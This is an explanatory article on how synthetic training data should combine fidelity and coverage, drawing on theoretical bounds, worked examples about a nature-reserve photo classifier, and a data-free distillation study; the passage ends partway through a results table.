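# Diversity and coverage of synthetic training data: why generated points should spread out without leaving the data distribution

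## What it means to cover a distribution without leaving it

Synthetic training data are examples that a program or model produces and that developers use to train another model, either instead of real examples or alongside them. Developers use them when real examples are scarce, private, expensive to label, or too few in the cases that matter most. The review *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) describes such data as artificial records that mimic the distribution of some original data, and focuses on the output of modern generative models. More broadly, the term also covers the output of much simpler programs, such as one that fills a spreadsheet with numbers drawn from a formula.

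Synthetic datasets are largest for text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), made to pretrain a family of language models, four of which share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion for the model described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). *It's All Training* (2026) presents language models pretrained only on synthetic text, all generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. For images, researchers type the name of an object into a text-to-image model and train a classifier on the resulting pictures. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (Zhao, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines prediction models for tables that were pretrained on artificial tables, often millions of them, each sampled from a randomly drawn mechanism. Synthetic data can also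 be used to train one neural network to imitate another. *Synthetic data generation method for data-free knowledge distillation in regression neural networks* (Zhou and Chiam, 2023) studies how to do this when the original training data are unavailable. A large network, the teacher, labels invented inputs, and a smaller one, the student, trains on those labels.

Suppose a nature reserve has ten animal species, and its managers want an app that names the animal in a visitor's photograph. The *target distribution* is all the photographs that visitors will submit, together with how often each kind appears. Perhaps 300 in every 1,000 show deer and only 5 show an otter. Real collections are often this uneven. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) quotes the creators of one dataset of animal photographs, who found a few families with many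 images and a long tail of families with few, and attributed this to how common or rare the animals are in the wild.

The *support* of the target distribution is the set of photographs that could turn up at all. It includes a blurred photograph of an otter at dusk, even though such photographs are rare, but not one of an otter with six legs. Given enough visitors, almost any image has some tiny chance of appearing, so the boundary is fuzzy, and in practice researchers use "support" to mean the region where examples occur with appreciable frequency. A *mode* is a distinct kind of example within the distribution. Each species is a mode, but so is a fawn lying in long grass or a deer drinking, and the number of modes depends on how finely one divides them.

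Computers usually judge how alike two photographs are by comparing their *embeddings*. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, often several hundred, which serves as a position in a space where similar photographs are close together. Comparing pixels directly works poorly because moving the camera slightly changes nearly all of them. Words such as "near", "gap" and "cluster" refer to distances in the embedding space, so they depend on the network that computes it. If the network ignores backgrounds, it will place an otter on ice right beside an otter on grass, and distances in that space won't reveal a shortage of winter scenes.

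### The two requirements and their four combinations

Good synthetic data must resemble the target distribution (*fidelity*) and reach all parts of it (*coverage*). Zhou and Chiam similarly want generated points to overlap with the real distribution and be "well spread out from each other". *SynQuE* (2025), a method for ranking synthetic datasets, is also based on two indicators, distribution matching and diversity.

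One checks fidelity by looking for a real photograph near each generated one, and coverage by looking for a generated photograph near each real one. Because the two checks start from different sets of photographs, a generated batch can pass either check and fail the other.

Say the managers generate 1,000 photographs. In the best case the batch is *close and spread*, meaning it contains all ten species, with the weather, poses and bad framing found in visitors' real photographs.

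A batch that is *close but clustered* might hold 1,000 convincing photographs, 950 of which show an adult deer, side-on, in sunshine. A person who inspects them one at a time will approve every one, because the fault appears only in the batch as a whole. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in current image generators. They had thirteen text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025 produce pictures for 200 object classes, trained classifiers on the pictures alone and tested the classifiers on real photographs. When the prompt was only the class name, newer generators followed prompts better but gave worse training data. The paper attributes the decline partly to a narrowing towards a polished, attractive style. Texture and fine detail had also drifted from those of real photographs, and the experiment does not settle how much each change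 contributed.

The *spread but off target* batch shows all ten of the reserve's species in every season, painted in watercolour. The pictures differ widely and in the right ways, but if none of them lies near a photograph that a visitor would take, coverage in the strict sense is zero. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) splits the total mismatch between two datasets into a part due to location (generated examples sit away from any real one) and a part due to allocation (too many examples crowd around some real modes and too few around others). A batch displaced as a whole can then score badly on location and tolerably on allocation. Adamkiewicz and colleagues use two measures that do not separate location from allocation, and read low values on both as a sign that the images have shifted to a different domain. In a mixed case, fairly common in practice,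 some generated examples reach every part of the target while many others stray. Coverage is then high and fidelity low, and filtering out the strays might make the batch usable.

The last case is a batch that is *clustered and off target*, such as 1,000 near-copies of one cartoon deer. Filtering can't help because nothing in the batch is worth keeping.

### Why diversity is a different thing from coverage

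*Diversity* means how much the generated examples differ from one another. It is popular largely because one can compute it from the batch alone, whereas measuring coverage requires real data for comparison.

*Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) treats a task as a probability distribution over a space of all possible examples. A high-quality dataset lies entirely inside the support of that distribution. A highly diverse dataset is close to uniform over the whole space, so its diversity need not depend on the task. Taken literally, this definition would make the most diverse dataset of images or text worthless, because almost all possible images are random static and almost all character strings are gibberish. Havrilla and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest aiming for uniformity over natural sentences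 when the data is language. This change requires examples to be realistic, which is a good part of what fidelity was supposed to ensure.

A high diversity score can mislead in two ways. The batch may vary only within a small part of the target distribution, such as 1,000 otters on different rocks in different light when the target includes nine other species. Or it may vary because much of it is unrealistic. *SynAE* (2026) shows the second problem in synthetic records of AI agents using software tools. One method blanks out parts of real records and fills them in again. As the share of blanked material rose, diversity scores improved but nearly all fidelity scores got worse, so choosing a setting by diversity score alone would have favored heavy blanking. A cruder method, duplicating records, lowered both fidelity and diversity.

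The choice of diversity measure also matters. *Persona Generators* (2026), a paper on producing varied descriptions of imaginary people, compares six measures and points out that some can be satisfied without covering the distribution well. A handful of extreme outliers will maximise the volume that the examples enclose while leaving the interior empty. Maximising the average distance between examples can produce a sparse population with large holes.

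Diversity and coverage can also rank the same datasets differently. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) tests Simula, a system that plans its output from a taxonomy (a branching list of the topics in a field). Real datasets were sometimes more diverse than Simula's and sometimes less, as measured by distances between embeddings, but they almost always covered less of the taxonomy. The coverage comparison assumes that the taxonomy represents the field fairly. If it lists topics that no user will ever raise, real datasets score lower for omitting topics that the target distribution also omits.

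Papers in this literature use "diversity" and "coverage" inconsistently, so readers have to check what each paper means by them. Wang and colleagues use "diversity" for how well a text dataset covers the modes of a reference, which is coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard do the reverse, measuring what they call coverage with scores of a sample's internal variety.

### Three meanings of "spread out"

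A batch that stays inside the support and includes every species can still contain them in different proportions. The managers of the reserve could ask for 300 deer and 5 otters, matching their real proportions, or for 100 of every species. They could also ask for extra otters, dusk scenes and whatever else the app tends to get wrong. All three batches are realistic and include every species, but they will produce different models.

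Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call the first policy *reflection*, where the sample is a miniature of the population, and the second *coverage*. In its strong form, coverage requires at least one example from every relevant part of the population, in any proportion. (This is narrower than the sense used above, under which a faithful miniature can also have good coverage.) They compared the policies on US census records, where the task was to predict a person's income from facts such as age, education and working hours. They drew samples of about 31,000 people from the Californian training records. For one sample, they matched the state's proportions of age, sex and race. For another, they gave people a higher chance of selection the fewer similar people there were, which reduces the share of common kinds of people and increases the share of rare ones. Every record was real, so the results could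 not be due to differences in fidelity.

In California, the model trained on the miniature had a mean squared error of 0.792, practically the same as a model trained on all the available records, while the model trained on the flattened sample had an error of 0.832. When the models were applied to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the one trained on the flattened sample did better in 41 of the 50, with an average improvement of 4%. Its predicted incomes also depended less on whether a person was White (62.2% of the Californian data) or Native American (0.9%). A measure of this dependence was 0.164, compared with 0.240 for the model trained on the miniature. Average error counts every person equally, so a model that minimises it on a miniature mainly fits the majority, which works well as long as the majority stays the same.

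Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also drew a sample by a method that explicitly favours sets of dissimilar people. This sample was about seven times as diverse as the flattened sample by their measure of enclosed volume, and it was more mixed by race. But its group disparity, which the added diversity was meant to reduce, was worse, at 0.214.

The right policy depends on what the data are for. Reflection is the only defensible choice when people will compute statistics from the synthetic records. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) write in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that when an organisation shares synthetic records in place of confidential ones, any analysis *f* that the recipient cares about must give nearly the same answer on the synthetic dataset as on the real one, *f*(*S̃*) ≈ *f*(*S*). For example, the recipient might want the proportion of people in the data who are men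 born in Paris in 1993, which a batch with equal numbers from every city would get wrong. The US Census Bureau works under the same constraint with the 2020 census, for which it generates synthetic microdata that preserve selected population counts while adding noise to protect individuals. Reflection also suits a model that will be used on the same population it was trained on and judged only by its average accuracy.

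An even spread suits a model that has to work for every group, or in places where the mix of cases isn't yet known. It also suits test sets. SynthBio, a set of artificial biographies that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard discuss, is deliberately balanced by gender and nationality and includes unusual occupations such as spy, so that researchers can evaluate a model on data that doesn't just follow real-world proportions.

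Favouring rare and hard examples makes most sense when the dataset already has plenty of ordinary real ones. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe a clinical dataset in which few patients suffer an adverse event. The analyst keeps the real records and generates additional patients only from the group with the event. The synthetic patients alone are very unrepresentative, but adding them improves the combined dataset. Difficulty can also be used in place of rarity. Zhou and Chiam search for inputs on which the student and teacher models disagree most, because the student can still learn from those. Both approaches can reduce fidelity, because a generator has seen few examples of rare events, and the inputs that cause the most disagreement may be ones that no real source would produce.

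Judging whether synthetic data stays within the target distribution requires knowing that distribution, which may differ from the data already in hand. The K2 Team used worked reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems to expand their models' support *beyond* natural text, because explicit reasoning is scarce on the web. This text differs from existing web text, but whether it falls outside the target distribution depends on what users will ask of the model. For a general-purpose model, no one can specify that distribution in advance.

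Developers of general-purpose models for tables have the same problem and try to solve it by making the generator as broad as they can, but a broad design does not guarantee coverage. Zhao and colleagues reconstructed four such generators and checked how many real benchmark datasets had a synthetic table of similar structure close by. On one collection of classification problems, the best generator produced a close match for 57.9% of the datasets, while another, which the researchers had to rebuild from its published description, produced none. The model with the broadest generator also predicted best, but it differed from its rivals in architecture and training too. Most of the link between accuracy and support from similar synthetic tables disappeared once the researchers removed each model's average level of support.

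## Why gaps, repetition and stray points each cost accuracy

A trained model has to produce answers for inputs that were not in its training data. The crudest method is to copy the answer of the nearest training example, and even this method shows why the placement of examples matters. Suppose the true answer changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between two inputs (such a function is called Lipschitz). If the nearest example is at distance *d*, its answer differs from the correct one by at most *L* × *d*. The average error is therefore at most *L* times the average distance between new inputs and their nearest training examples.

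Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and three generators each produce ten examples. The first spaces them evenly, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The second puts five at 0.25 and five at 0.75. The third covers too wide a range, with one example every 0.5 from 0.25 to 4.75, so only two fall between 0 and 1.

| Generator | Mean distance, 10 examples | Largest distance, 10 examples | Mean distance, 50 examples |
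|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Bunched | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Too wide | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

With ten examples, the bunched and the too-wide generators do equally badly, but with fifty, the wide one does better. It now places an example every 0.1, so ten land inside, and the result matches that of ten well-placed examples. The bunched generator makes 25 copies at each of its two spots and does no better than before. Generating more examples can make up for straying, although it takes five times as many here. It can't fill a gap where the generator never places an example.

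A similar argument applies to many real models, although they do more than copy. Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, studied models that predict a number. The *fill distance* is the largest distance from any input in a pool to its nearest training example (the third column of the table). They proved an upper bound on the model's worst expected error that grows linearly with the fill distance, provided that nearby inputs have similar expected answers and that the model's error also changes gradually. They also tested two kinds of regression model on three datasets. Training sets chosen to shrink the fill distance, by a form of k-center selection, gave much lower maximum errors than sets chosen by other methods.

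However, Climaco and Garcke give examples in which the average error was little or no lower than with random selection. A likely reason is that closing the largest gaps means using examples on remote inputs, which hardly affect the average if they are also rare.

### How much a near-copy is worth

Statisticians measure the cost of repetition by the *effective sample size*, the number of independent samples that would estimate an average equally well. Suppose *n* samples come in clusters of *m*, and any two members of a cluster have correlation *r*. The effective sample size is then

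*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Suppose a cluster has *m* samples, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation *r*. Their sum has variance *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ², where the second term comes from the pairs that vary together. This is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times the variance for *m* independent samples, so the cluster estimates a mean only as precisely as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent samples would. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses the same factor, called the design effect, to calculate how many extra students a trial needs when it assigns whole seminar groups to a teaching method.

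If the managers of the nature reserve generate 1,000 otter pictures, 20 from each of 50 prompts, and pictures from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.9 in whatever quantity is being averaged, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.9 = 18.1. The 1,000 pictures then carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. If the managers make 200 pictures per prompt instead, the total rises to 10,000, but the effective sample size is still about 55. If they write 500 prompts and make two pictures from each, the total is still 1,000, but the effective sample size rises to about 526.

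Even a weak correlation can change a conclusion. Sikkel, Francis and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, measured calcium signals in 155 heart cells from 20 rats, half of them with heart failure. When they treated the cells as independent, the time the signal took to reach half its peak differed between sick and healthy rats with a *p*-value of 0.018, which most journals would accept as significant. When they accounted for the correlation between cells from the same rat, which was only 0.12, the *p*-value rose to 0.109.

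The formula is exact for estimating an average, but training a classifier is a different task. Twenty near-copies of an otter in changing light may still help a network learn to ignore lighting. So 55 indicates the scale of the loss but does not predict accuracy. Repetition also makes the usual test of accuracy unreliable. If the managers hold back a random fifth of the pictures as a test set, nearly every test picture will have near-copies in the training set, and the score will overstate the model's accuracy on new pictures.

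### Wrong proportions and the density ratio

Suppose foxes appear in 10% of visitors' photographs but in only 1% of the generated ones. An app that gets every fox wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 1% on new generated photographs and 10% on visitors' photographs.

The *density ratio* is the real frequency of an input divided by its synthetic frequency. Here it is 10 for foxes and about 0.91 (90% divided by 99%) for everything else. If the synthetic fox pictures resemble real fox photographs, multiplying each synthetic mistake by its ratio and averaging over all synthetic pictures gives the real error. The real error is therefore at most the synthetic error times the largest density ratio. The app that fails on every fox reaches this limit.

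*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) deals with this situation, in which the inputs change in frequency while the answer to each stays the same. The standard remedy is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each example's error during training by its density ratio. Ten fox pictures among 1,000 then count as a hundred. This corrects the proportions, but the model still has only ten foxes to learn from, and the uneven weights lower the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 550 (by another standard formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares). The developer must also know or estimate the ratios, and much of the existing theory assumes that they have an upper limit or are known exactly. If the generator produces no foxes at all, the ratio is 10% divided by zero, and there is no fox picture to weight.

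### What a gap does to the guarantee

In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) worked out what can and cannot be proved in each of these situations. They consider a two-label classifier trained on inputs from a synthetic distribution and then applied to inputs from a real one. They assume that a given input has the same label probabilities in both. They measure the classifier's *excess error*, which is how much more often it errs than the best possible classifier, one that always picks the likelier label.

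They distinguish three cases. In the *absolutely continuous* case, the synthetic distribution gives some probability to every region where real data can occur. In the *mixed* case, part of the real distribution lies where the synthetic probability is zero, and in the *singular* case, all of it lies there.

When a model trains on *n* examples from the distribution it will face, their bound on the excess error is proportional to √(ε + *c*/√*n*), where ε is the misfit that remains even for the best model of the chosen type and *c* depends on how flexible that type is. Theorem 3 extends this rate to synthetic data in the absolutely continuous case. If the density ratio never exceeds *M*, the quantity under the root grows by a factor of at most *M*. A ratio of 10, as for the foxes, multiplies the bound by about 3.2. If ε is zero, reversing that increase takes *M*², or 100, times as many samples.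 That figure is pessimistic, as such bounds usually are, because ten times as many pictures would be enough to restore the number of foxes.

If the ratio has no upper limit but its square has a finite average, the bound still shrinks, but halving the bound takes 256 times as many samples, compared with 16 times as many when the ratio has an upper limit.

Odunlami and colleagues tested this case with points on a plane. The real points filled a ring, and the synthetic ones filled a disk that contained it, so the synthetic data covered the whole target but also strayed into the hole. They trained small networks 100 times on each kind of data and tested them all on real points. Error fell at a comparable rate for both. But at small sample sizes, results varied much more from run to run for the networks trained on the disk, because the number of training examples that fell in the ring varied by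 chance. The researchers advise using many more synthetic examples than real ones, which is usually feasible because synthetic examples are cheap.

Theorem 4 gives a negative result for the mixed case. A classifier could pick the likelier label wherever synthetic data occur and the less likely label everywhere else. If the model type is flexible enough to imitate this classifier to within a small error, some setting of its weights is almost perfect on synthetic data and almost as wrong as possible on the uncovered part of the real data. A developer who has only synthetic data cannot detect the problem, however many examples they generate, because this classifier differs from one that always picks the likelier label only where no synthetic example falls. A more flexible model type makes the worst case worse because it can imitate the classifier more closely. In the singular case, the same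 construction applies to all the real data, and if every input has one certain label, the real error can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

Synthetic data also needs to do more than lie near the real data. Suppose the real points lie along a line and the synthetic points lie along a parallel line a thousandth of a unit away. The Wasserstein distance between them, which is the average distance the synthetic points would have to move to become the real ones, is tiny. But the lines share no points, so a classifier whose output changes abruptly enough between them can be right on one and wrong on the other.

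The nearest-point argument fails here because it assumed that answers change gradually. Theorem 7 restores that assumption by limiting how fast scores can change. A classifier of this kind computes a score and picks one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. If the score at some point is 2 and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, the label can't flip within a distance of 0.5. The same reasoning applies to the score that the best possible classifier would use. We can draw a ball around each synthetic point that the model classifies correctly, with the smaller of these two distances as its radius. Neither label can flip inside the ball, so the model still agrees with the best classifier there. The excess error is therefore at most the probability that a real example falls outside all the balls.

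This restores a guarantee even when the two distributions do not overlap. The balls are small near the boundary between two classes, where scores are close to zero, and everywhere for a network whose score can change steeply. Forcing the network to be smoother enlarges its safe distances but may leave it too inflexible to fit the data. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) relies on a similar condition for models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. Its bound contains a penalty equal to the product of the loss's greatest slope, the weight on the synthetic part, and a Wasserstein distance. Theorem 4 shows why such bounds need a limit on the slope.

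### Worst cases and ordinary training

Odunlami and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces a terrible classifier, since a proof that one exists does not establish that training will find it. They began with identical real and synthetic disks and slid the synthetic one away. The result depended on the direction. When the disk moved across the boundary between the two classes, one class disappeared from the training data and error jumped almost at once to the level of random guessing. At a shift of 0.225, the best runs still had the lowest possible error, while the worst were at chance. When the disk moved along the boundary, both classes stayed in the training data and the median error remained well below chance even after the disks had separated, though runs still varied widely.

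They then turned to photographs, taking 10,400 real images from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. There were 1,300 images from each of eight categories, four of big cats and four of bears. A vision-language model wrote a caption for every image, and image generators made new pictures from the captions. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each made a full set, and HunyuanImage 3.0 made 1,000 pictures, for a total of 32,200. Because every generated picture had a real counterpart with the same caption, the real and generated images should have differed little in subject matter.

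Two distributions are singular exactly when some perfect test can tell them apart. The researchers trained a network to distinguish real pictures from generated ones, and it was right almost every time, although many of the generated pictures look photorealistic to people. They took this as evidence that the supports of the two distributions are mostly separate. The evidence is indirect, because the accuracy was slightly below 100% and a network may pick up faint traces of image processing that are irrelevant to which animal the picture shows.

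Next they deliberately built the perverse classifier by training a network on correctly labelled synthetic pictures and real pictures with inverted labels. It misclassified 0.5% of the synthetic pictures and 99.25% of the real ones. Tests on synthetic pictures alone would not have revealed the problem. But producing this classifier required real pictures with false labels, and the researchers say that normal training would almost certainly never produce one like it.

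For the ordinary case, the researchers trained 90 networks from 14 families, including convolutional networks and transformers, on synthetic pictures alone. Within each generator's data, networks with lower synthetic error tended to have lower real error too. The relation was strongest for Qwen-Image, where synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in real error (*r*² = 0.92). Synthetic test results can therefore help a developer choose between architectures. But the two errors can be highly correlated and still differ greatly, so the developer needs real data to measure how good the chosen network is. The supports of the synthetic and real data seem to be separate, so the researchers attribute the good behaviour to the networks themselves, which tend to extend what they have learned in sensible ways. It is not yet known why they do so.

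### Stray points and the labels they carry

In the theory of Odunlami and colleagues, straying does much less harm than leaving a gap. Stray examples use up part of the budget, while a gap removes the theory's guarantee unless the model and the true answer both change slowly enough for nearby examples to stand in for the missing ones. Two things can make straying more harmful than this.

Stray points can reduce accuracy when the model is too simple to fit both them and the target data. Suppose the true answer is *x*² and the model is a straight line fitted by least squares. Trained on inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the line has an average error of 0.064 on that range. Trained on inputs spread evenly from 0 to 5, it tilts to follow the steeper part of the curve, and its average error between 0 and 1 rises to 2.0, about thirty times as large. More examples from the wider range don't help,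 because the line already fits that range as well as a line can. Large neural networks are flexible enough to be less affected, but small student models may not be.

Synthetic points can also have wrong labels. Odunlami and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an input has the same label probabilities whether it is real or synthetic, but in practice the label comes from a prompt or a teacher network. A generator asked for an otter may draw something closer to a mink, and the picture is still labeled an otter. A teacher network labels every input it receives, and its labels may be arbitrary for inputs unlike its training data. With two possible labels and unlimited data, a flexible model can still learn the right answer for an input if fewer than half of that input's labels are wrong. If more than half are wrong, adding data generated the same way reinforces the wrong answer.

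Labels can also break the assumption when they are all correct. Suppose foxes and badgers each make up 10% of real photographs, and some of these photographs are so blurred that the animal is equally likely to be either. If the generator makes the usual number of badgers but only a tenth of the usual number of foxes, just one blurred picture in eleven will show a fox, and a model trained on these pictures will learn to label blurred animals "badger" with confidence. The same happens whenever a developer deliberately changes the class proportions, for instance to balance them.

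### A bound that uses real examples

The guarantees above concern models trained on synthetic data alone. Often a developer also has a handful of real examples, and Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*, derived a bound for that case. They divide the space of examples into *K* regions and bound the model's expected loss on real data by a sum of several terms. The main ones are:

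- the model's loss on synthetic data
- the average difference between its outputs for real and for synthetic examples in the same region
- the amount by which its outputs vary within a region, which they call local robustness
- a term for chance variation, which shrinks as either dataset grows

The theorem applies only if every region that holds a real example also holds a synthetic one, which makes coverage a precondition rather than a term in the sum. The bound measures closeness through the model's outputs, so real and synthetic pictures may differ greatly as long as the model's outputs for them are similar. The perverse classifier gives contrary answers to a real picture and its synthetic twin, so the second term would be large if the two fell in the same region. Detecting this disagreement requires real examples, so the result does not conflict with Theorem 4.

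Nguyen and colleagues conclude that synthetic examples should be both close to real ones and diverse. The formula supports closeness more directly than diversity. If a generator repeated a single picture for each region, the model's outputs on synthetic data would not vary within a region, and that part of the robustness term would be zero. The case for diversity depends on training, because a model trained on varied examples from a region is more likely to produce consistent outputs on the real examples there.

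The bound is also loose, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. One of their experiments, on satellite images in ten classes, used 160 real images, 5,000 synthetic ones and 20 regions. With those numbers and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound's term for chance variation alone is about 0.55 at 95% confidence, while the trained model misclassified 5.3% of the test images.

Its practical value is the training method they derived from it, which adds penalties for the second and third terms. They adapted CLIP, a pretrained model that links images and text, to ten image datasets with 16 real and 500 synthetic images per class. Average accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 84.2% for real images alone and 86.3% for the best earlier method that used synthetic images. On four datasets they also switched each penalty on and off. Using both raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, though on aircraft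 photographs the closeness penalty alone did better (74.8%) than both together (74.3%). They ran their full method with one random seed and averaged the earlier methods over three, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. They varied the penalties but not the spread of the synthetic images, so the results do not test the advice about diversity.

### When even spacing beats random draws

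A developer who knows the target region exactly can choose where to put the examples instead of drawing them at random. Random draws clump and leave gaps. With ten random points between 0 and 1, the average distance from a location in that interval to the nearest point is about 0.049, almost twice the 0.025 for ten evenly spaced points.

*Discrepancy theory* studies how evenly points can fill a space. If points are evenly spread in a cube with sides of length 1, the fraction of them in any box inside the cube with one corner at the origin should be close to the box's volume. The *star discrepancy* is the largest difference between this fraction and the box's volume over all such boxes. It is 0.05 for the ten evenly spaced points and 0.25 for the ten bunched at 0.25 and 0.75. The Koksma–Hlawka inequality limits the error in estimating a function's average from its values at the points. The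 error is at most the star discrepancy times a number that measures how much the function varies.

*Enhancing accuracy of deep learning algorithms by training with low-discrepancy sequences* (Mishra and Rusch, 2020) applies the inequality to neural networks that imitate slow scientific simulations. The function is the network's error at each input. Its average over the training points is the training error, and its average over the cube is the error on new inputs, so evenly spread training points keep the two close. For *N* points in *d* dimensions, the difference shrinks like 1/√*N* if the points are random and like (log *N*)^*d*/*N* if they are well constructed, which is much faster when *d* is small.

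In the experiments, Sobol points (a standard evenly spread sequence) had a clear advantage over random ones in moderate dimensions. On a projectile problem with seven inputs, using ten times as many training points cut the error about tenfold with Sobol points and about 4.5-fold with random ones. The theory requires a function without sharp bends, and smoothness mattered in the experiments too. In a test with three inputs, networks with a smooth response had much lower errors when trained on Sobol points than on random ones. Networks built from ReLU units, whose response has a kink, did no better on Sobol points than the smooth networks did on random ones.

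The advantage weakens as dimensions are added, because of the factor (log *N*)^*d*. With 20 inputs, Mishra and Rusch expect this factor to dominate until there are about 2^20 training points, roughly a million. Ordinary grids are worse. A million points in 20 dimensions allow only two grid positions along each axis, so a slab of almost no thickness can contain half the points. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026) gives this as the reason grids have very bad discrepancy in many dimensions, and *High-Dimensional Quasi-Monte Carlo via Combinatorial Discrepancy* (2025) notes that the number of points classical grid-based rules need grows exponentially with the dimension.

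Random points do better. *The star discrepancy of a union of randomly digitally shifted Korobov polynomial lattice point sets depends polynomially on the dimension* (2025) recounts a result that the number of well-chosen points needed for a given star discrepancy grows only in proportion to the dimension. Random draws achieve this order, and in 2025 no one had an explicit construction that matched it. Novak and Pillichshammer (2025), in *Generalized Discrepancy of Random Points*, studied other measures of evenness, which average the mismatch over all boxes instead of taking the worst one. By those measures, the number of random points required grows exponentially with the dimension (the curse of dimensionality), even when one draws them from the most favourable density of the type they considered.

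Sobol points did somewhat better than theory suggests in the hardest test that Mishra and Rusch ran, which was to predict the lift of an aircraft wing from 20 numbers describing its shape. Error fell at the same rate for Sobol and random points, as expected in so many dimensions, but it was always lower for Sobol points, which needed about a fifth as many simulations to reach a given accuracy. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the target distribution was uniform over a known cube, so no training point could fall outside it, and a simulator computed every label, so none had to be guessed.

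## A small case in which both requirements fail: copying a network without its data

Sometimes a developer has a trained network but not the data it was trained on. For example, a hospital might share a diagnostic model but keep its patient records private, and a company might need a smaller copy of the model to run on a small device. *Data-free distillation* trains this copy, called the student, on synthetic inputs, with the original network as its teacher. The developer has to choose those inputs without knowing the distribution of the real data.

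Zhou and Chiam studied this problem in 2023 for teachers that predict a number, at a time when most work on distillation concerned classifiers. In their main experiments the teacher had one hidden layer of 500 units, and the student had 25 or 50. They trained the student to minimise the squared disagreement

*L*(*x*) = (*T*(*x*) − *S*(*x*))²,

where *T*(*x*) and *S*(*x*) are the teacher's and student's outputs for an input *x*. They kept the networks and the training procedure fixed and compared ways of choosing *x*.

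### Three sources of inputs

The simplest source of synthetic data is random draws. Zhou and Chiam had rescaled every feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so they drew each feature independently from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. These draws spread widely but don't preserve the relationships between features. If the features include height and weight, for example, the draws will include very tall people who weigh very little.

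Random draws can also waste effort on inputs where the student already matches the teacher. Fang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, point out that comparing two networks across the whole input space is impossible in high dimensions. They instead train a generator to keep finding inputs on which the networks disagree. Kang and Kang adapted this idea to numerical predictions in 2021. Their generator turns random noise into an input *x*, and they train it to minimise

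−(*T*(*x*) − *S*(*x*))² + β‖*x*‖² + γ*S*(*x*)².

The first term rewards disagreement, and the other two discourage extreme inputs and extreme student outputs. The generator and the student take turns training. No term rewards variety, so if one input scores best, the generator does best by producing it every time, at least until the student has learned it. This can lead to mode collapse, where a generator produces only a few of the kinds of example it should.

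Zhou and Chiam's own method has no generator. They draw random points and move each one a few steps in the direction that increases disagreement fastest:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + η∇(*T*(*x*ₜ) − *S*(*x*ₜ))².

Here η is the step size. For the tabular data they took two steps with η = 0.1. Each point starts from its own random draw and moves only a little, so the batch should keep much of the spread of those draws.

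Following Kang and Kang, they also mixed in fresh random draws. They gave the generated or moved points a weight α in the student's loss and the random draws a weight 1 − α, and lowered α during training. In separate runs they set α to 1, which leaves out the random draws, and doubled the number of generated points to keep the total the same.

### How far a moved point can travel

Suppose the disagreement changes by at most *K* per unit of change in any one feature. With *d* features, its gradient has length at most √*d* × *K*. One step covers η times the length of the gradient, so after *t* steps

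‖*x*ₜ − *x*₀‖ ≤ η*t*√*d* *K*.

With two steps of size 0.1, the limit is 0.2√*d* *K*. Zhou and Chiam derive a similar limit for the generator. Once training has converged, the inputs it produces can lie at most √*d* *K*/(2β) from the origin. They set β to 0.00001, so this limit is 50,000√*d* *K*, which hardly constrains the generator.

The proof for moved points assumes plain gradient steps, but the experiments used RMSProp, which divides each component of the gradient by a running average of its recent size. With RMSProp, no feature can move by more than η/√(1 − ρ) in one step, where ρ is the weight that the running average gives to past values. If ρ is 0.9, a common setting, two steps move a feature by at most 0.63 standard deviations.

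Both limits apply to a point's distance from its random starting point, and neither restricts its distance from real data. If the random draws imitate real inputs poorly, the moved points start away from the real data and stay close to where they started.

### Plots and test errors

Zhou and Chiam plotted real and generated points together at several stages of training, using UMAP, which flattens many-dimensional data into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The generator's points gathered in one or two tight clusters and left the rest of the space empty. Later in training, many of them lay where there were no real data, so the generator appeared to fail on both coverage and fidelity. Some of the moved points also clustered, but the others were much more spread out and stayed closer to the real data.

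The researchers then measured each student's error on real test data from seven tabular datasets. The table gives the root mean squared errors for the 25-unit student. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

| Dataset (features) | Teacher | Random draws | Generator + random | Moved + random | Generator alone | Moved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactiv (21) | 0.1441 | 0.1588 | 0.1606 | 0.1562 | 0.1693 | 0.1599 |
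| Cpusmall (12) | 0.1672 | 0.1840 | 0.1875 | 0.1817 | 0.1918 | 0.1822 |
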